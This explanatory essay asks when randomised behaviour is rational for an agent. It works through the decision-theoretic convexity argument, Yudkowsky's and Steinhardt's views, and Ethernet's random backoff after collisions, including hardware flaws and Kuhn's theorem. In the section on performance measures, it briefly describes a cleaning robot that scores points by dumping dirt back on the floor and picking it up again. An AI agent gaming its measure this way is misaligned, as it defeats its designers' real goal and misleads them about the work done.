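# Why randomised behaviour can be rational for an agent: the Ethernet backoff protocol and other cases

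## What a rational agent is, and the argument that it never needs chance

Computers on an early Ethernet, a type of local network, shared a single cable, and when two of them sent at the same moment, their signals garbled each other. The standard remedy is for each computer to wait a random length of time before sending again. Yet according to a short argument in decision theory, a rational agent never gains by leaving its choice to chance.

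Engineers use chance in many places like this one. Stephen Wolfram's notes to *A New Kind of Science* describe randomness as a common way to avoid deadlocks, in which the parts of a system block one another, and add that it needs no communication between the parts. Decision theorists have mostly been more sceptical. The economist Robert Aumann found it "difficult to accept" that serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin. Leonard Savage helped found Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent gives probabilities to whatever it does not know and takes the option with the best expected result. He attributed the need for randomisation to "the imperfection of actual people". Icard (2019) quotes both remarks in *Why Be Random?* and asks which assumption of the argument against chance has failed when the argument looks sound but chance still seems prudent in some situation.

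### Agents, policies and performance

Russell and Norvig (2010), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the standard textbook of artificial intelligence, define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. This definition is broad enough to include a pocket calculator, though they doubt that calling it an agent helps anyone understand calculators. The definition also includes a station on an Ethernet cable, which senses signals on the wire and acts by sending or staying silent.

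An agent's *percept history* is everything it has perceived up to the present moment. Its *policy* is the rule by which that history determines what it does. A *deterministic policy* assigns exactly one action to each percept history, so one can picture it as an enormous table with a row for every history and an action at the end of each row. The textbook name for that table, seen from outside, is the agent function. A *randomised policy* assigns probabilities to the actions instead, and the agent then draws one of them. (Whether a definition built around tables has room for an agent that draws random numbers is a harder question than it looks.)

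Comparing policies requires a *performance measure*, which scores the sequence of states that the environment goes through. It scores the environment rather than the agent's opinion of itself, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by deceiving itself. Designers can still choose a bad measure. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for each load of dirt it picks up can score highly by dumping the dirt back on the floor and picking it up again.

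A *rational agent* picks, for each percept history, an action that it can expect to maximise the performance measure, given the evidence in that history and any knowledge its designer built in. An action can therefore be rational and still turn out badly. Russell and Norvig give the example of a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. He was unlucky but not irrational, because crossing was a good idea given everything he knew. Similarly, one occasion when a coin happened to land well does not refute the case against randomising, because that case compares average results.

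### Why a lottery cannot beat its best ticket

Suppose an agent must choose from a finite set of actions without knowing which state *s* of the world obtains. It gives each state a probability *p*(*s*), and *U*(*a*, *s*) is the performance that action *a* brings in state *s*. The expected performance of *a* is then

EU(*a*) = Σ*ₛ* *p*(*s*) *U*(*a*, *s*).

Now let the agent choose by lottery, with probability δ(*a*) of taking action *a*. These probabilities are never negative and they add up to 1. The expected performance of the lottery is

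EU(δ) = Σ*ₐ* δ(*a*) EU(*a*) ≤ max*ₐ* EU(*a*).

The value of a lottery over actions is a weighted average of the values of those actions, so it can't exceed the value of the best one. If the lottery gives any probability to an inferior action, it does strictly worse than the best action. If every action in it is equally good, the lottery is as good as each of them. A donkey between two identical bales of hay may therefore toss a coin to choose, but it gains nothing by doing so.

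LaValle (2006), in *Randomized Strategies*, a section of a textbook on planning, gets the same result for an agent that minimises costs: the best lottery puts probability one on the cheapest action, which makes it no lottery. Icard states the point more generally. A way of valuing lotteries, *V*, is convex if mixing two of them never yields more than the same mixture of their values:

*V*(*r*δ₁ + (1 − *r*)δ₂) ≤ *r* *V*(δ₁) + (1 − *r*) *V*(δ₂), for every *r* between 0 and 1.

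This condition is convexity, which gives the *convexity argument* its name, and expected performance meets it with equality. Showing that chance is strictly useful requires a case in which the right measure of value is not convex.

Icard's example is a driver at a stop sign on an empty road. Stopping costs 1.1 in time, fuel and brake wear. Driving through costs nothing unless a patrol officer is watching, which has probability 0.1, and then the ticket costs 20. The expected cost of driving through is therefore 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the driver should stop. Deciding by a fair coin has an expected cost of (1.1 + 2)/2 = 1.55, which is better than driving through but worse than stopping. Biasing the coin does not make it better than stopping, because driving through with probability *q* has an expected cost of 1.1 + 0.9*q*, which is lowest when *q* = 0. The two options would cost the same only if the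 chance of an officer were exactly 5.5 per cent, and then every value of *q* would have the same expected cost.

The argument so far covers a single decision, but it extends to an agent that acts many times and could make a fresh random draw at every step. Suppose the agent makes all its draws before it starts, drawing an action for every percept history it might meet and writing the results in a table. Its behaviour has the same probabilities as before, since an early draw is as random as a late one, but the finished table is a deterministic policy. For instance, an agent that tosses a fair coin after each of two possible percepts has in effect picked one of four tables, each with probability 1/4. The randomised policy is therefore equivalent to a lottery over deterministic policies, and at least one of those must do as well as the average. Game theorists call this equivalence Kuhn's theorem.

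### Yudkowsky's lock and Jaynes's remark

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Worse Than Random*, draws a much stronger conclusion from this. He holds that randomness "hath no power", and that if adding noise improves an algorithm, some step of the original must have been doing worse than random.

The example is a push-button lock with four steps and twenty numbers, which makes 160,000 combinations. A lockpicker keeps entering 0-0-0-0, even though it fails every time. Random entries would be better, but only because the lockpicker knows that the combination stays the same, so one that has failed will fail again. If the combination changed every second, repeating 0-0-0-0 would work as well as entering random combinations. A lockpicker who knows the combination is fixed can do better still by trying the combinations in order. This takes about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000. Random entry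 takes 160,000 tries on average, and has about a 37 per cent chance of not having opened the lock after that many.

Yudkowsky argues more generally that if someone knows enough to see that a particular deterministic method is unusually bad, the same knowledge should yield a deterministic method that beats the random one. When a randomised search performs badly, a programmer adjusts the formula that sets the probabilities rather than looking for purer noise. An ordinary pseudo-random generator, a deterministic program that turns a starting number into a sequence that looks random, works as well as a physical noise source.

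The physicist Edwin Jaynes had held the same view. Jaynes (1995), in *Probability Theory*, headed one section "The Folly of Randomization", and Icard quotes the 2003 edition, where Jaynes remarks that for every randomised way of doing something there is a non-randomised way that gets better results from the same data but "requires more thinking". The last clause is a concession, because thinking takes time and effort, and the remark leaves open whether the better results justify them.

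The idea still guides research. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a programme to estimate a neural network's average output by deduction from its structure, with an error no larger than random sampling would leave in the same time. Suppose an alarm goes off only when three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. Estimating the alarm's frequency by sampling takes about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the three, which takes about three million runs in all. ARC cites Yudkowsky's principle in support of the programme, but its results in 2025 covered only special cases, such as networks with random weights, so the general claim was still a conjecture.

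Yudkowsky allows two exceptions. Using all of one's knowledge may take more computing than it saves, and an agent may face an adversary who can predict its choices. Yudkowsky's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) discusses the second case at length. If a cleverer opponent at rock-paper-scissors knows your method, you will lose with any method they can predict, but a true random source limits your losses to one game in three. Yudkowsky insists that randomness doesn't make you play well and only makes the opponent's intelligence useless.

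The same essay examines an apparent proof that chance helps. The weighted majority algorithm combines the yes-or-no predictions of *n* simple algorithms, called "experts". All the experts start with equal weight. The algorithm predicts whichever answer has more weight behind it, then halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. If the best expert makes *m* mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 2.41(*m* + log₂ *n*) mistakes. A randomised version, which predicts "yes" with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind "yes", makes at most 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n* mistakes on average. When *m* is large, the second bound is not much more than half the first.

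Yudkowsky points out that both figures are upper bounds on errors in the worst case, where the environment is an adversary that can foresee every deterministic prediction but, by assumption, not the random draws. If the adversary also had the random numbers, the better bound would no longer hold. He predicts that the deterministic version should make fewer mistakes on ordinary data, provided that some of the experts are better than chance. The logic seems right as far as it goes, since a lower upper bound does not prove fewer errors.

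A condition near the end of that essay matters more for the stations on the cable. Yudkowsky borrows a short version of the convexity argument from a commenter called Nominull, and it holds *barring* an environment that reacts to the form of the algorithm apart from its output. A station that sends again immediately after every collision resembles the lockpicker stuck on 0-0-0-0, and Yudkowsky's advice would be to find it a cleverer fixed rule. But both stations run the same rule, so they will both wait for whatever fixed time a designer writes into it, and collide again. Neither of the exceptions in *Worse Than Random* fits this case, because the other station is not an adversary and neither station is short of computing time. The lockpicker did not face this problem, because the lock's combination did not depend on the method used to guess it.

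### Steinhardt's reply

In *The Power of Noise*, Steinhardt (2014) sided with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in a running dispute with Yudkowsky. Steinhardt accepts the convexity argument as "pretty iron-clad", as Aaronson had before him. The argument is that once the probabilities of the inputs are fixed, some deterministic strategy in any collection does at least as well as the collection's average. But Steinhardt denies that one should always reason from fixed probabilities.

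Randomising can help in everyday cases. Someone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors can stop losing, on average, by playing at random. The opponent only has to be a better player, not a superintelligence. Randomising can also make a trade possible. Suppose a seller values an object at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. The buyer cannot afford to buy it outright, but can pay $450 for a 50 per cent chance of getting it. The seller then gives up $400 of expected value for $450, and the buyer gets $500 of expected value for $450, so each gains $50 in expectation.

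The trade is an odd counterexample because both parties have all the probabilities they need. The buyer would do better getting the object for certain at $450, as the convexity argument predicts, but the seller would refuse. The seller's response depends on what the buyer proposes, and the seller would accept the lottery. Steinhardt admits that the two could bet on an event that both think 50 per cent likely instead of tossing a coin, but they may not want to reveal their beliefs, or may not trust each other to report them honestly.

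In other cases, the agent doesn't know the relevant probabilities. In a trial of a job-training programme, random assignment guards against differences between the groups that nobody has thought of, whereas the Bayesian alternative requires a model of every factor that might affect earnings. Similarly, a programmer who writes a sorting routine doesn't know what lists other people will use it on. If the routine works well only for lists from a certain probability distribution, users can't tell from a single list whether they have met that requirement, and every program that calls the routine is subject to it too. Adding a random step to the routine lets the programmer promise good average running time on *every* list.

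A formal version of the question in complexity theory, called P versus BPP, is whether a deterministic algorithm can solve, in comparable time, every problem that a fast randomised algorithm solves with a tiny chance of error on each input. Steinhardt argues that if the strong thesis were a simple truth, the answer should be easy, yet in 2014 the problem had long been open. Most researchers expected the answer to be yes. Icard agrees that this is the expected answer, and concludes that this part of complexity theory offers little support for randomising. That is a fair reading, but expecting a yes does not make the deterministic algorithm easy to find.

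Steinhardt's last argument is that mathematicians have solved hard problems by thinking about random objects. It seems to merit less weight here, because it shows that probability is a good tool for proofs but not that an agent should act at random.

### Three premises

None of these replies touches the algebra. They press on what the algebra takes for granted, and that comes to three things.

The argument assumes that the agent has probabilities for what it faces. Without *p*(*s*) it cannot calculate expected performance, and some other standards of value are not convex. Suppose someone hides a button in one hand and asks a friend to guess which. In the worst case, a guess of "left" or "right" is certain to fail. A coin toss succeeds half the time whichever hand holds the button, so its worst case is better than that of either fixed guess. A Bayesian will answer that the friend should consider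 which hand people tend to use and bet on that one. Icard accepts this answer for anyone who has time to work out sensible probabilities. An agent that has run out of time should take the best-looking option it has found, and sometimes that option involves a random draw.

The convexity argument also assumes that the agent's choice of policy does not affect how others behave, since it compares lotteries δ while holding *p*(*s*) fixed. If others respond to the policy itself, *p* varies with δ, and the value of a lottery may no longer be the average of the values of its parts. The familiar example is an opponent who learns the agent's policy before moving, which Icard sets aside early on as a case where the benefit of chance is trivial. The assumption also fails when the others are neither hostile nor informed but run the same policy, as identical stations do, because changing the policy for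 one changes it for all.

Lastly, the agent must be able to carry out any deterministic policy, with whatever memory that takes. Drawing all the actions in advance produces a table with a row for every percept history. Russell and Norvig estimate that such a table for chess would have at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. A compact program can often replace the table, but only if it can keep track of the differences between histories on which the table's actions depend. For an agent with too little memory, the convexity argument still guarantees that some table does as well as the lottery, but not that the agent can follow it. A driver who meets a long series of stop signs and forgets each one has this difficulty.

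## Two Ethernet stations after a collision

In the 1970s, engineers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto built an experimental Ethernet to link personal computers, printers and file stores. *Ethernet* (Metcalfe and Boggs, 1976) describes a version with 100 stations along a kilometre of coaxial cable. The cable only carried signals, and no central machine decided which station could send. Metcalfe and Boggs avoided a central controller because it could break down or become a bottleneck, and its cost would weigh heavily on a small network. The stations therefore had to settle among themselves which should send next, and they could communicate only over the cable they were competing for.

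A station sends its data in *frames* (Metcalfe and Boggs call them packets), which carry the addresses of their sender and receiver. Every frame travels along the whole cable, and normally only the station it is addressed to copies it. If two frames overlap, their signals mix and no station can read either. Most networks today use switches that keep the signals apart, but on a shared cable the stations have to recover from collisions themselves.

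### The procedure

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) later published a standard for Ethernets that carry ten million bits a second. Under this standard (IEEE, 1985), a station with a frame to send does the following.

1. **Listen.** The station checks whether a signal is passing, which engineers call *carrier sensing*. If the cable is busy, the station holds its frame back.
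2. **Send.** Once the cable falls silent, the station leaves a gap of 9.6 microseconds and starts to send.
3. **Detect.** While it sends, the station watches for interference from another sender. This is *collision detection*. The stations of Metcalfe and Boggs did it by comparing each bit they received from the cable with the bit they were trying to send.
4. **Jam.** After detecting a collision, the station sends another 32 bits of arbitrary content and then stops.
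5. **Wait.** The station draws a random number and stays silent for that many slots.
6. **Retry.** The station goes back to the first step with the same frame.

Stations send the jam in step 4 because they don't all detect a collision at the same time. If the first station to detect it stopped transmitting immediately, its signal might be too short for the other sender to detect. The other sender would then keep transmitting a damaged frame.

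Collisions happen even though stations listen before sending, because a signal takes time to travel. A station at one end of the cable may hear nothing while a frame from the other end is still on its way. Once a frame has reached both ends, every station senses it and waits, so the rest of the frame is safe from collision. Two frames can therefore collide only if their senders start within the short time a frame takes to reach both ends.

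Metcalfe and Boggs point out that this commonly happens when two stations each get a frame to send while a third is already sending. Carrier sensing, which prevents most collisions, makes both stations wait until the third has finished, and then they "pile on together". The 1985 standard makes this collision certain, because a station that has waited out the gap between frames must send even if the cable has become busy again.

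### The slot and the window

Stations measure their waits in slots. In the 10 Mb/s standard, a slot is 512 bit times. A bit time is the time it takes to send one bit, 0.1 microseconds, so a slot lasts 51.2 microseconds. *Ethernet Specification* (1980), an earlier document from Digital, Intel and Xerox, explains how this number was chosen. It may take up to 450 bit times for a signal to cross the network and for signs of a collision to return, and the jam may take another 48. The slot has to be longer than the total of 498 bit times. Frames must also last at least one slot, so that the sender is still sending when signs of a collision reach it.

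The length of the slot also matters for the wait. If two stations start waiting at the same time and one waits a slot longer, it will sense the other's signal when it is ready to send, and hold back. A difference of one slot is therefore enough to separate them.

The rule for choosing the wait is called *truncated binary exponential backoff*. After the *n*th collision of a frame, the station draws a whole number *r*, with equal probability for each value, from the window

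0 ≤ *r* ≤ 2ᵏ − 1, where *k* = min(*n*, 10),

and waits *r* slots. The window contains two numbers after the first collision, four after the second and eight after the third. It reaches 1,024 numbers after the tenth collision and then stops growing, which is why the name includes "truncated". The longest possible wait is 1,023 slots, or about 52 milliseconds. After 16 failed attempts (the original and 15 retries) the station gives up and reports an error. The doubling is mainly for cables on which many stations compete.

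The rule uses very little of the station's percept history. The standard's short program for it stores the number of attempts to send the current frame and the current window size. It draws a new random number after each collision and resets the count for the next frame.

### Why a fixed wait fails

Suppose a designer replaces the random draw with a fixed wait of five slots. The two stations collide, stop, wait five slots and collide again. A wait of five hundred slots only delays the next collision. Varying the wait on a fixed schedule doesn't help either. If the schedule is three slots after the first collision, eight after the second and one after the third, both stations follow it and collide each time.

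In *CSMA/CD backoff* (1997), a ruling on how to read the standard, IEEE considered whether a station could keep *k* at zero and so retry immediately every time. It said no, because a station may not wait less on average than the backoff rule prescribes. Two stations that both did this would also have collided on all 16 attempts.

A proof by induction shows that no deterministic policy can do better. Let stations A and B follow the same deterministic policy π, and let *h*ₜ and *h*′ₜ be their percept histories after *t* short time steps. The proof assumes that the stations start with the same percept history, so *h*₀ = *h*′₀, and that whenever they both do the same thing, they both perceive the same thing on the cable next.

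Now suppose the histories are equal at some step *t*. A deterministic policy assigns exactly one action to each history, so A's action π(*h*ₜ) and B's action π(*h*′ₜ) are the same. Both stations then perceive the same result, so *h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*′ₜ₊₁. Since the histories are equal at the start, they are equal at every step by induction.

So whenever A sends, B sends at the same moment, and their frames collide. The stations can avoid further collisions only if both stop sending, and then the frames are never delivered.

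The proof holds however much memory and computing time the stations have. More thinking, Jaynes's alternative to chance, doesn't help here because both stations reach the same conclusion.

The same obstacle arises in leader election, when identical machines have to choose one of themselves. Aspnes's *Leader Election* calls a system symmetric if one can swap its machines around without changing how the system behaves. Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* considers a ring of machines that have no identities and run the same program. At the start, every machine is in the same state and every channel carries the same messages. The system can keep returning to such configurations, so no algorithm is certain to finish with a leader.

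Deterministic stations can avoid a second collision if A always waits zero slots and B always waits one, and no random rule can improve on that. But this requires them to have different policies, or a common policy that uses some difference between them, such as their station addresses.

### The same stations with random waits

The induction fails if the stations choose randomly, because equal histories no longer guarantee equal actions. Two stations with the same history and randomised policy have the same *probabilities* of acting, but they may act differently.

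After the first collision, each station randomly draws 0 or 1. The four possible pairs of draws are equally likely. The stations collide again if both draw 0 or both draw 1, so the chance of a second collision is 1/2. If the numbers differ, the station with 0 sends first. The other station finds the cable busy when its wait ends, so it holds back until the first frame has finished and then sends its own.

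When both stations draw from a window of *w* numbers, they pick the same number with probability 1/*w*. The chance of colliding again is therefore 1/2 after the first collision, 1/4 after the second and 1/8 after the third. Multiplying the first *n* − 1 of these probabilities gives the chance that a contest reaches its *n*th collision.

| Collision | Window | Chance of colliding again | Chance of getting this far |
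|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0 to 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3rd | 0 to 7 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 4th | 0 to 15 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| 5th | 0 to 31 | 1/32 | 1/1,024 |
| 10th | 0 to 1,023 | 1/1,024 | 2⁻⁴⁵ |
| 15th | 0 to 1,023 | 1/1,024 | 2⁻⁹⁵ |
| 16th | none (give up) | – | 2⁻¹⁰⁵ |

The expected number of collisions is the chance that there is a first, plus the chance that there is a second, and so on:

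1 + 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/1,024 + … ≈ 1.64.

After the first collision, the two stations can expect about 0.64 more collisions before one of them gets through. Half of all contests end at the first retry, and 63 out of 64 end by the third.

All 16 attempts fail only if the stations draw equal numbers 15 times in a row. The first ten draws all match with probability 2^−(1 + 2 + … + 10), or 2⁻⁵⁵, and each of the other five matches with probability 2⁻¹⁰. The probability that all 15 match is therefore 2⁻¹⁰⁵, or about one in 4 × 10³¹. The standard treats 16 failures as a sign that the cable is broken or overloaded, which is a safe inference when only two stations share the cable. If both stations instead waited a fixed time, they would keep colliding after the first collision and report an error on a working cable.

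These figures are for the case where only the two stations have anything to send, each has just one frame, both always detect their collisions, and both have had the same number of collisions with their current frame. If their counts differ, the chance that they choose the same slot is one over the size of the larger window, so another collision is less likely than if both used the smaller window.

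In the calculation, both stations also start their waits at exactly the same moment, which real stations seldom do. Small differences in timing don't prevent another collision, though, if both stations wait the same number of whole slots. Brown works out the timing in *Apparatus for generating pseudo-random numbers in a communication system*, a patent for the network company 3Com. If B starts sending slightly later than A, A's signal reaches B before B's reaches A, so B detects the collision first and stops earlier by the same small amount. After equal waits, the two start again about as close together as before, and collide.

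### What happened to the convexity argument

The first retry is simple enough to show where the argument against chance goes wrong. Suppose both stations follow a policy of waiting one slot with probability *q* and no slots otherwise. They separate if one waits and the other doesn't, and the chance of that is

*V*(*q*) = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

The two deterministic policies, *q* = 0 and *q* = 1, both have a value of zero. An even mixture of them has a value of 1/2, which is more than the average of the two policies' values. So this measure of value is not convex, and randomising can do strictly better than either deterministic policy.

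The average in the convexity argument would be correct if a single coin toss chose the policy for both stations. Either both would wait or neither would, and they would collide either way. When each station tosses its own coin, there are two more outcomes, in which only one station waits. No deterministic policy shared by both stations can produce these outcomes. The convexity argument fails here because it assumes that others behave the same whatever policy the agent chooses.

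### Why each wait needs a new draw

Suppose each station draws 0 or 1 after the first collision and keeps that number for all its retries. Half the time the numbers differ and the contest ends. Otherwise they are equal, and every later attempt fails, as it would with a fixed wait. With a limit of 16 attempts, the expected number of collisions is (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5, compared with about 2 if the stations drew again from the same two numbers each time. A bigger window makes equal draws less common, but with a single draw from 1,024 numbers, one pair in 1,024 would still collide on every attempt.

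Some real network cards came close to this. *Weird behaviour of Winbond ethernet chips*, a web page by a teacher of computer networking, reports tests on cards with chips made by Winbond. The teacher left one end of the cable without its usual terminator, so that every frame bounced back and collided with itself, and timed the retries with an oscilloscope. A card could wait for different times before its second and fourth retries, but it repeated the same waits for every frame. The chips seemed to choose the whole schedule of waits at random when the computer started up and then keep it, so two cards with the same schedule would collide on every retry.

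One of the people who lent cards for the tests had used two of them at home for years without trouble. This could easily happen if the chips drew their fixed schedules from the standard's windows. Half of all pairs would have different first waits, so they would always separate at the first retry, with the same card going first every time. The other half would have at least two collisions in every contest, though the chance of two identical schedules would be only 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The average over all pairs would still be 1.64 collisions, as it is under the standard's rule, but under that rule bad luck with one frame has no bearing on the next.

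### Why the draws must be independent

The calculation assumed that each station draws its numbers independently of the other. Under the 1985 IEEE standard, designers should minimise the correlation between the numbers that any two stations generate at any given time.

Most stations get their numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which is deterministic. If two stations use the same generator and seed, and have drawn the same number of times, their next numbers will be equal. The induction proof then applies to them, with the generator's state as part of the policy, so they collide every time even though their waits may look random to an observer.

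In Brown's scenario, two stations start up at the same moment, so their pseudo-random generators begin in step. The stations collide, detect the collision at the same time and get the same number, and this can repeat through all 16 attempts. Brown's remedy is a counter that runs at half speed while its station is sending. Colliding stations rarely send for exactly the same length of time, so Brown expects the counters to fall out of step. Brown admits that no pseudo-random generator eliminates the chance of endless collisions.

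The seed also limits how much the rule can achieve. The 15 draws use 105 random bits in all, hence the figure of 2⁻¹⁰⁵, or about one in 4 × 10³¹. Suppose instead that each station starts its generator from a random 32-bit seed and that the generators have stayed in step since. The seeds will match with probability 2⁻³², about one in four billion, and if they match, every attempt fails. That is still very unlikely, but vastly more likely than 2⁻¹⁰⁵.

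A physical source of noise doesn't solve the problem by itself. Intel's *Collision live lock avoidance for multi-mac chips*, a patent granted in 2003, describes an Ethernet controller that takes its random numbers from a fast counter. An oscillator drives the counter at a speed that varies with temperature, and the controller reads the counter when it detects a collision. This works adequately for controllers in separate machines, but manufacturers had begun to put several controllers on one chip, and two of those might be on the same stretch of network. If they share an oscillator, they get the same numbers. Even if each has its own oscillator, they are at nearly the same temperature, so their numbers are correlated. At worst they keep colliding until they reach the limit on attempts, which Intel calls "live-lock".

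Yudkowsky's point that a pseudo-random generator does as well as physical noise therefore holds for the stations too, as long as their seeds differ. The lockpicker needs only one sequence of guesses, which works just as well if somebody at another lock is using it too. For the stations, whether the two sequences differ matters much more than the quality of each.

One of Intel's remedies is to give each controller on the chip a different fixed number, which might come from its address, and add it to every random draw. If two controllers draw the same number, their waits will still differ, solely because of the fixed numbers.

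## Whether a station that draws random numbers has a deterministic agent function

After its first collision, an Ethernet station waits either zero slots or one, and nothing it has perceived determines which. This fits poorly with the usual definition of an agent. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig describe an agent's behaviour by its agent function, which gives one action for each percept history. They write that specifying the action for every history says "more or less everything there is to say about the agent".

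In principle, an experimenter could fill in this table by presenting the agent with each history and writing down what it does. For a station, the entry for "one collision" would be 0 on some trials and 1 on others. Russell and Norvig note in a footnote that if the agent randomises, the experimenter has to try each history many times to estimate the probability of each action. The estimate would typically be off by about five percentage points after a hundred trials and half a point after ten thousand.

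The footnote changes the definition, because it replaces a table of actions with a table of probabilities. One can accept the change and let the function return probabilities, or keep the original definition and add either the random bits or the generator's seed to the function's input.

### Letting the function return probabilities

The function π gives the probability π(*a* | *h*) that the agent takes action *a* after history *h*. For the station, π(0 | one collision) = π(1 | one collision) = 1/2. An ordinary agent function is the special case in which each history gives one action probability 1. Icard describes the change as expanding the agent's options from a set of actions *A* to Δ(*A*), the set of all probability distributions over *A*.

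Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, normally defines a policy in this way, but uses the environment's current state instead of the full history. Learners have their own reason to randomise. A diner who always orders the dish they liked last time will never find a better one, and Icard mentions an influential rule that chooses each option with a probability proportional to how good it seems. When there is nothing left to learn and a single agent can see the whole state, at least one deterministic policy does as well as any other policy, as the convexity argument implies.

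This definition has the advantage that two stations can have exactly the same policy and still act differently. But describing each station separately leaves out how their draws are related. Two stations with the same seed would each fit the description perfectly, yet they would keep choosing the same delays and colliding. A single station's policy therefore cannot specify the low correlation between stations that IEEE asks for.

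The definition also depends on what a history contains. *Agents and Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, includes the agent's own earlier commands along with its percepts. These commands are redundant for a deterministic agent, because anyone who has the table can work them out, but they may not be for a randomising agent. Suppose one agent tosses a coin once and goes left twice or right twice, while another tosses a coin before each of its two moves. Both go left half the time on each move, so if neither can perceive its own moves, a table that gives probabilities for each percept history is the same for both. Stations avoid this problem because they can detect their own signals on the cable, so their percept histories include what they did.

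### Counting the random bits as percepts

The original definition still holds if the random number counts as one of the things the station perceives. Let *u* be a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. After one collision, the station waits zero slots if *u* is below 1/2 and one slot otherwise. Its action is then a function *f*(*h*, *u*) with exactly one value for each input. We can rewrite any randomised policy this way by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces whose lengths are the probabilities of the actions.

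Some hardware works roughly this way. Intel's Ethernet controller read a fast counter when it detected a collision, much as another device might read a thermometer. In *Agents and Environments*, an agent consists of a body and a controller, which gets its percepts from the body. The counter can therefore be inside the station and still supply percepts to the part that decides.

Course slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, also called *Intelligent Agents*, define an agent as a function from *runs* (alternating sequences of environment states and actions) to single actions. The environment may respond to the same action in several ways, but an agent always responds to a given run with the same action, so any random draw has to belong to the environment. The slides also count two agents as behaviourally equivalent if they have the same set of possible runs. That test would be too coarse for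 agents that make random draws themselves. For example, a station that waits one slot with probability 0.5 has the same possible runs as one that does so with probability 0.99, yet two stations of the first kind separate at the first retry half the time, and two of the second kind less than 2 per cent of the time.

Counting *u* as a percept shows where the induction proof fails. The stations' histories are equal only until they read different values of *u*. It also makes the relation between the two stations' numbers a fact about their environment. *Buridan's ass in coordination games* likewise treats a random number as something that both players observe. The players in that game get nothing if they choose different actions, and seeing the same random number lets them achieve something that they can't guarantee by choosing independently. Stations instead need different numbers so that they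 can act differently.

Treating the random number *u* as a percept makes every randomising agent deterministic, so the word "deterministic" no longer means much. It is also an odd percept, because it carries no information about the cable or the other station. In the convexity argument, an agent could ignore *u* without loss. It is useful to a station only because the other station probably has a different number.

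### Counting the seed as built-in state

Because a pseudo-random generator is deterministic, a station that uses one has an agent function in the original sense if the seed counts as part of the station.

Ertel (2025), in *Solutions for the Exercises*, does the same with memory. An agent with a memory may respond to the same input in two different ways, so its output is not a function of its input unless the contents of the memory count as a further input. *Agents and Environments* calls everything the agent has remembered its *belief state*. One function chooses a command from the belief state and the current percept, and another updates the belief state. A generator fits this scheme because the first function turns its current number into a wait, and the second replaces that number with the next.

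Russell and Norvig's definition of rationality makes the choice of action depend on "built-in knowledge" as well as on the percept sequence, according to *FAIKR Intelligent Agents*, a set of notes on the 2021 edition of their textbook. But a seed is hardly knowledge, because it is a number that can't be true or false of the network.

An engineer can test this description by resetting a station to the same seed and replaying the same percepts. The station will choose the same waits every time, so the many trials in Russell and Norvig's footnote will all agree. But the description doesn't capture the sense in which two stations follow the same rule. If seeds are 32 bits long, the backoff rule corresponds to as many as 2³² tables, about 4.3 billion, and the standard doesn't specify which of them a station has. Describing what the designer chose still requires probabilities, now over seeds.

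A station with a known seed has a deterministic agent function, and a station that reads physical noise has one only if the noise counts as a percept. The rule that all the stations share assigns probabilities, so when comparing rules it seems best to let the agent function return probabilities and to state separately that the stations' draws are independent.

### Eight tables and Kuhn's theorem

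A station could also do all its drawing in advance. With two possible first waits and four possible second waits, there are 2 × 4 = 8 plans:

| Table | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait after 1st collision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait after 2nd collision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each column is a small deterministic policy. Suppose a station picks one column at random, each with equal probability, before it sends anything, and then follows that column. For example, the probability that it waits one slot and then two is 1/8. A station that draws each wait when it needs it does the same with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

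If two stations each pick a table, there are 64 equally likely pairs. In 32 of them the first waits differ, so the stations separate at the first retry. In another 24 the first waits are equal but the second waits differ, so they separate at the second. In the remaining eight, both stations have the same table and still collide after two backoffs. The chance of this is 8/64 = 1/8, the same as the chance that two stations making fresh draws match twice.

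This is an example of Kuhn's theorem, which Harold Kuhn proved in 1953. Game theorists distinguish a *mixed strategy*, which draws a whole table once, from a *behaviour strategy*, which draws an action at each step. According to the theorem, if a player remembers everything they have perceived and done, every strategy of one kind has an equivalent of the other kind, which gives every outcome the same probability whatever the other players do.

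Multiplying the probabilities of the separate draws gives the probability of each table. The reverse calculation uses only the tables that agree with what the agent has done so far. The probability of each next action is the share of their total probability that belongs to tables prescribing that action. For example, after a first wait of zero, tables 1 to 4 remain, with a total probability of 1/2. Of these, only table 3 has a second wait of two, so that wait has probability (1/8) ÷ (1/2) = 1/4.

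This second calculation depends on memory, and the theorem can fail for agents that forget. Suppose a station picks with equal chance between table 1 (zero, then zero) and table 8 (one, then three). A station that draws step by step can reproduce this if it remembers its first wait. If it forgets, the closest it can come is to choose zero or three with equal chance at the second step. A quarter of the time it will then wait zero slots followed by three, which neither table prescribes.

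The Ethernet procedure already draws its random numbers partly in advance. After the second collision, a station picks a number from 0 to 3 and counts down. It could instead decide at each slot whether to send, with probability 1/4 in the first slot, 1/3 in the second if it hasn't yet sent, 1/2 in the third and 1 in the fourth. Each slot would still have an overall chance of 1/4, and the station would only need to keep track of how many slots had passed.

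The theorem also explains what was wrong with the Winbond cards, which seemed to reuse one schedule for every frame. There are 8 possible schedules for a frame's first two waits, and a full plan sets each frame's schedule separately, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 plans for two frames. The standard's rule makes all 64 equally likely, while a card that reuses its schedule is limited to the 8 plans that give both frames the same one.

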